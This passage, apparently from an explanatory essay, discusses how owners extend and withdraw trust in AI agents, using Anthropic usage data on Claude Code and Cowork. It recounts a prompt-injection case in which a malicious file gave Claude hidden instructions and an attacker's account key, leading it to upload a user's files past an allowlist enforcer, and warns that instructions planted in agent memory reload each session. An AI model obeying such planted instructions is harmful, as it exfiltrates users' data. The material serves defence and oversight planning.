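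Strong evidence is easier to get about the enforcer, because it is much simpler than a model, but an enforcer can still fail. Claude Cowork let its agent contact Anthropic's servers because the agent needed them to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could give Claude hidden instructions and the key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude then uploaded the user's files to that account, and the enforcer allowed it because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only the session's own key. Anthropic says the standard isolation software held and the component it had built itself failed, so long use by many people is useful evidence about enforcers too.

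### How people extend and withdraw trust

People already give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervised Claude, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

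This is a sensible way to supervise reversible work. It offers much less protection when a single command can do lasting damage, because the user sees the mistake only after it happens. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), so the interruptions are better evidence that users steer the work than that they catch dangerous actions.

These users were not following anything like the 3L rule. Full automatic approval covers trivial and disastrous actions alike, and a user's first 750 sessions may contain hardly any situations where disaster was possible. People who had a bad experience may also have stopped using the product, which would make the remaining users look more trusting. Users also apparently did not restart the count for each new model. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes in October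 2025 to over 45 in January 2026.

Claude also limited its own freedom by stopping to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 12% of its stops were requests for missing credentials or access. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments. An owner could check this by reviewing cases where the agent carried on as well as cases where it asked.

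Automated review is now the default on most of Anthropic's paid plans, so many new users start with a level of trust that earlier users reached only gradually. Anthropic reports that business users in this mode complete about 25% more code changes. That figure measures the benefit, which an owner still has to weigh against the possible loss.

Withdrawing trust has to be quicker than extending it. Clinton cites a survey in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. Anthropic's business customers can disconnect every outside service from Cowork at once, remove access from one group of users, or block only the actions that change data in one service. Clinton advises planning all three responses before an incident. Cowork also gives each session its own token, which an administrator can revoke without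 locking out the user. Expiring leases go further, because access ends unless someone renews it.

How much access an agent should lose after a failure depends on how early the failure comes. If an agent's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance that it will fail in its first 30 cases is 0.3%. A failure that early is strong evidence that the true rate is higher, and the owner should return the agent to its original scope. In Bishop and colleagues' method, one early accident likewise removes all confidence. After a long record, a single failure changes the estimate less, but the owner still needs to find the cause, since an attacker who has succeeded once can repeat the attack.

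Revoking the token may not remove the cause. Many agents keep notes and other memory between sessions, and Anthropic warns that an instruction planted there will load again each time the agent starts. The owner has to check or clear that memory before restoring any access.
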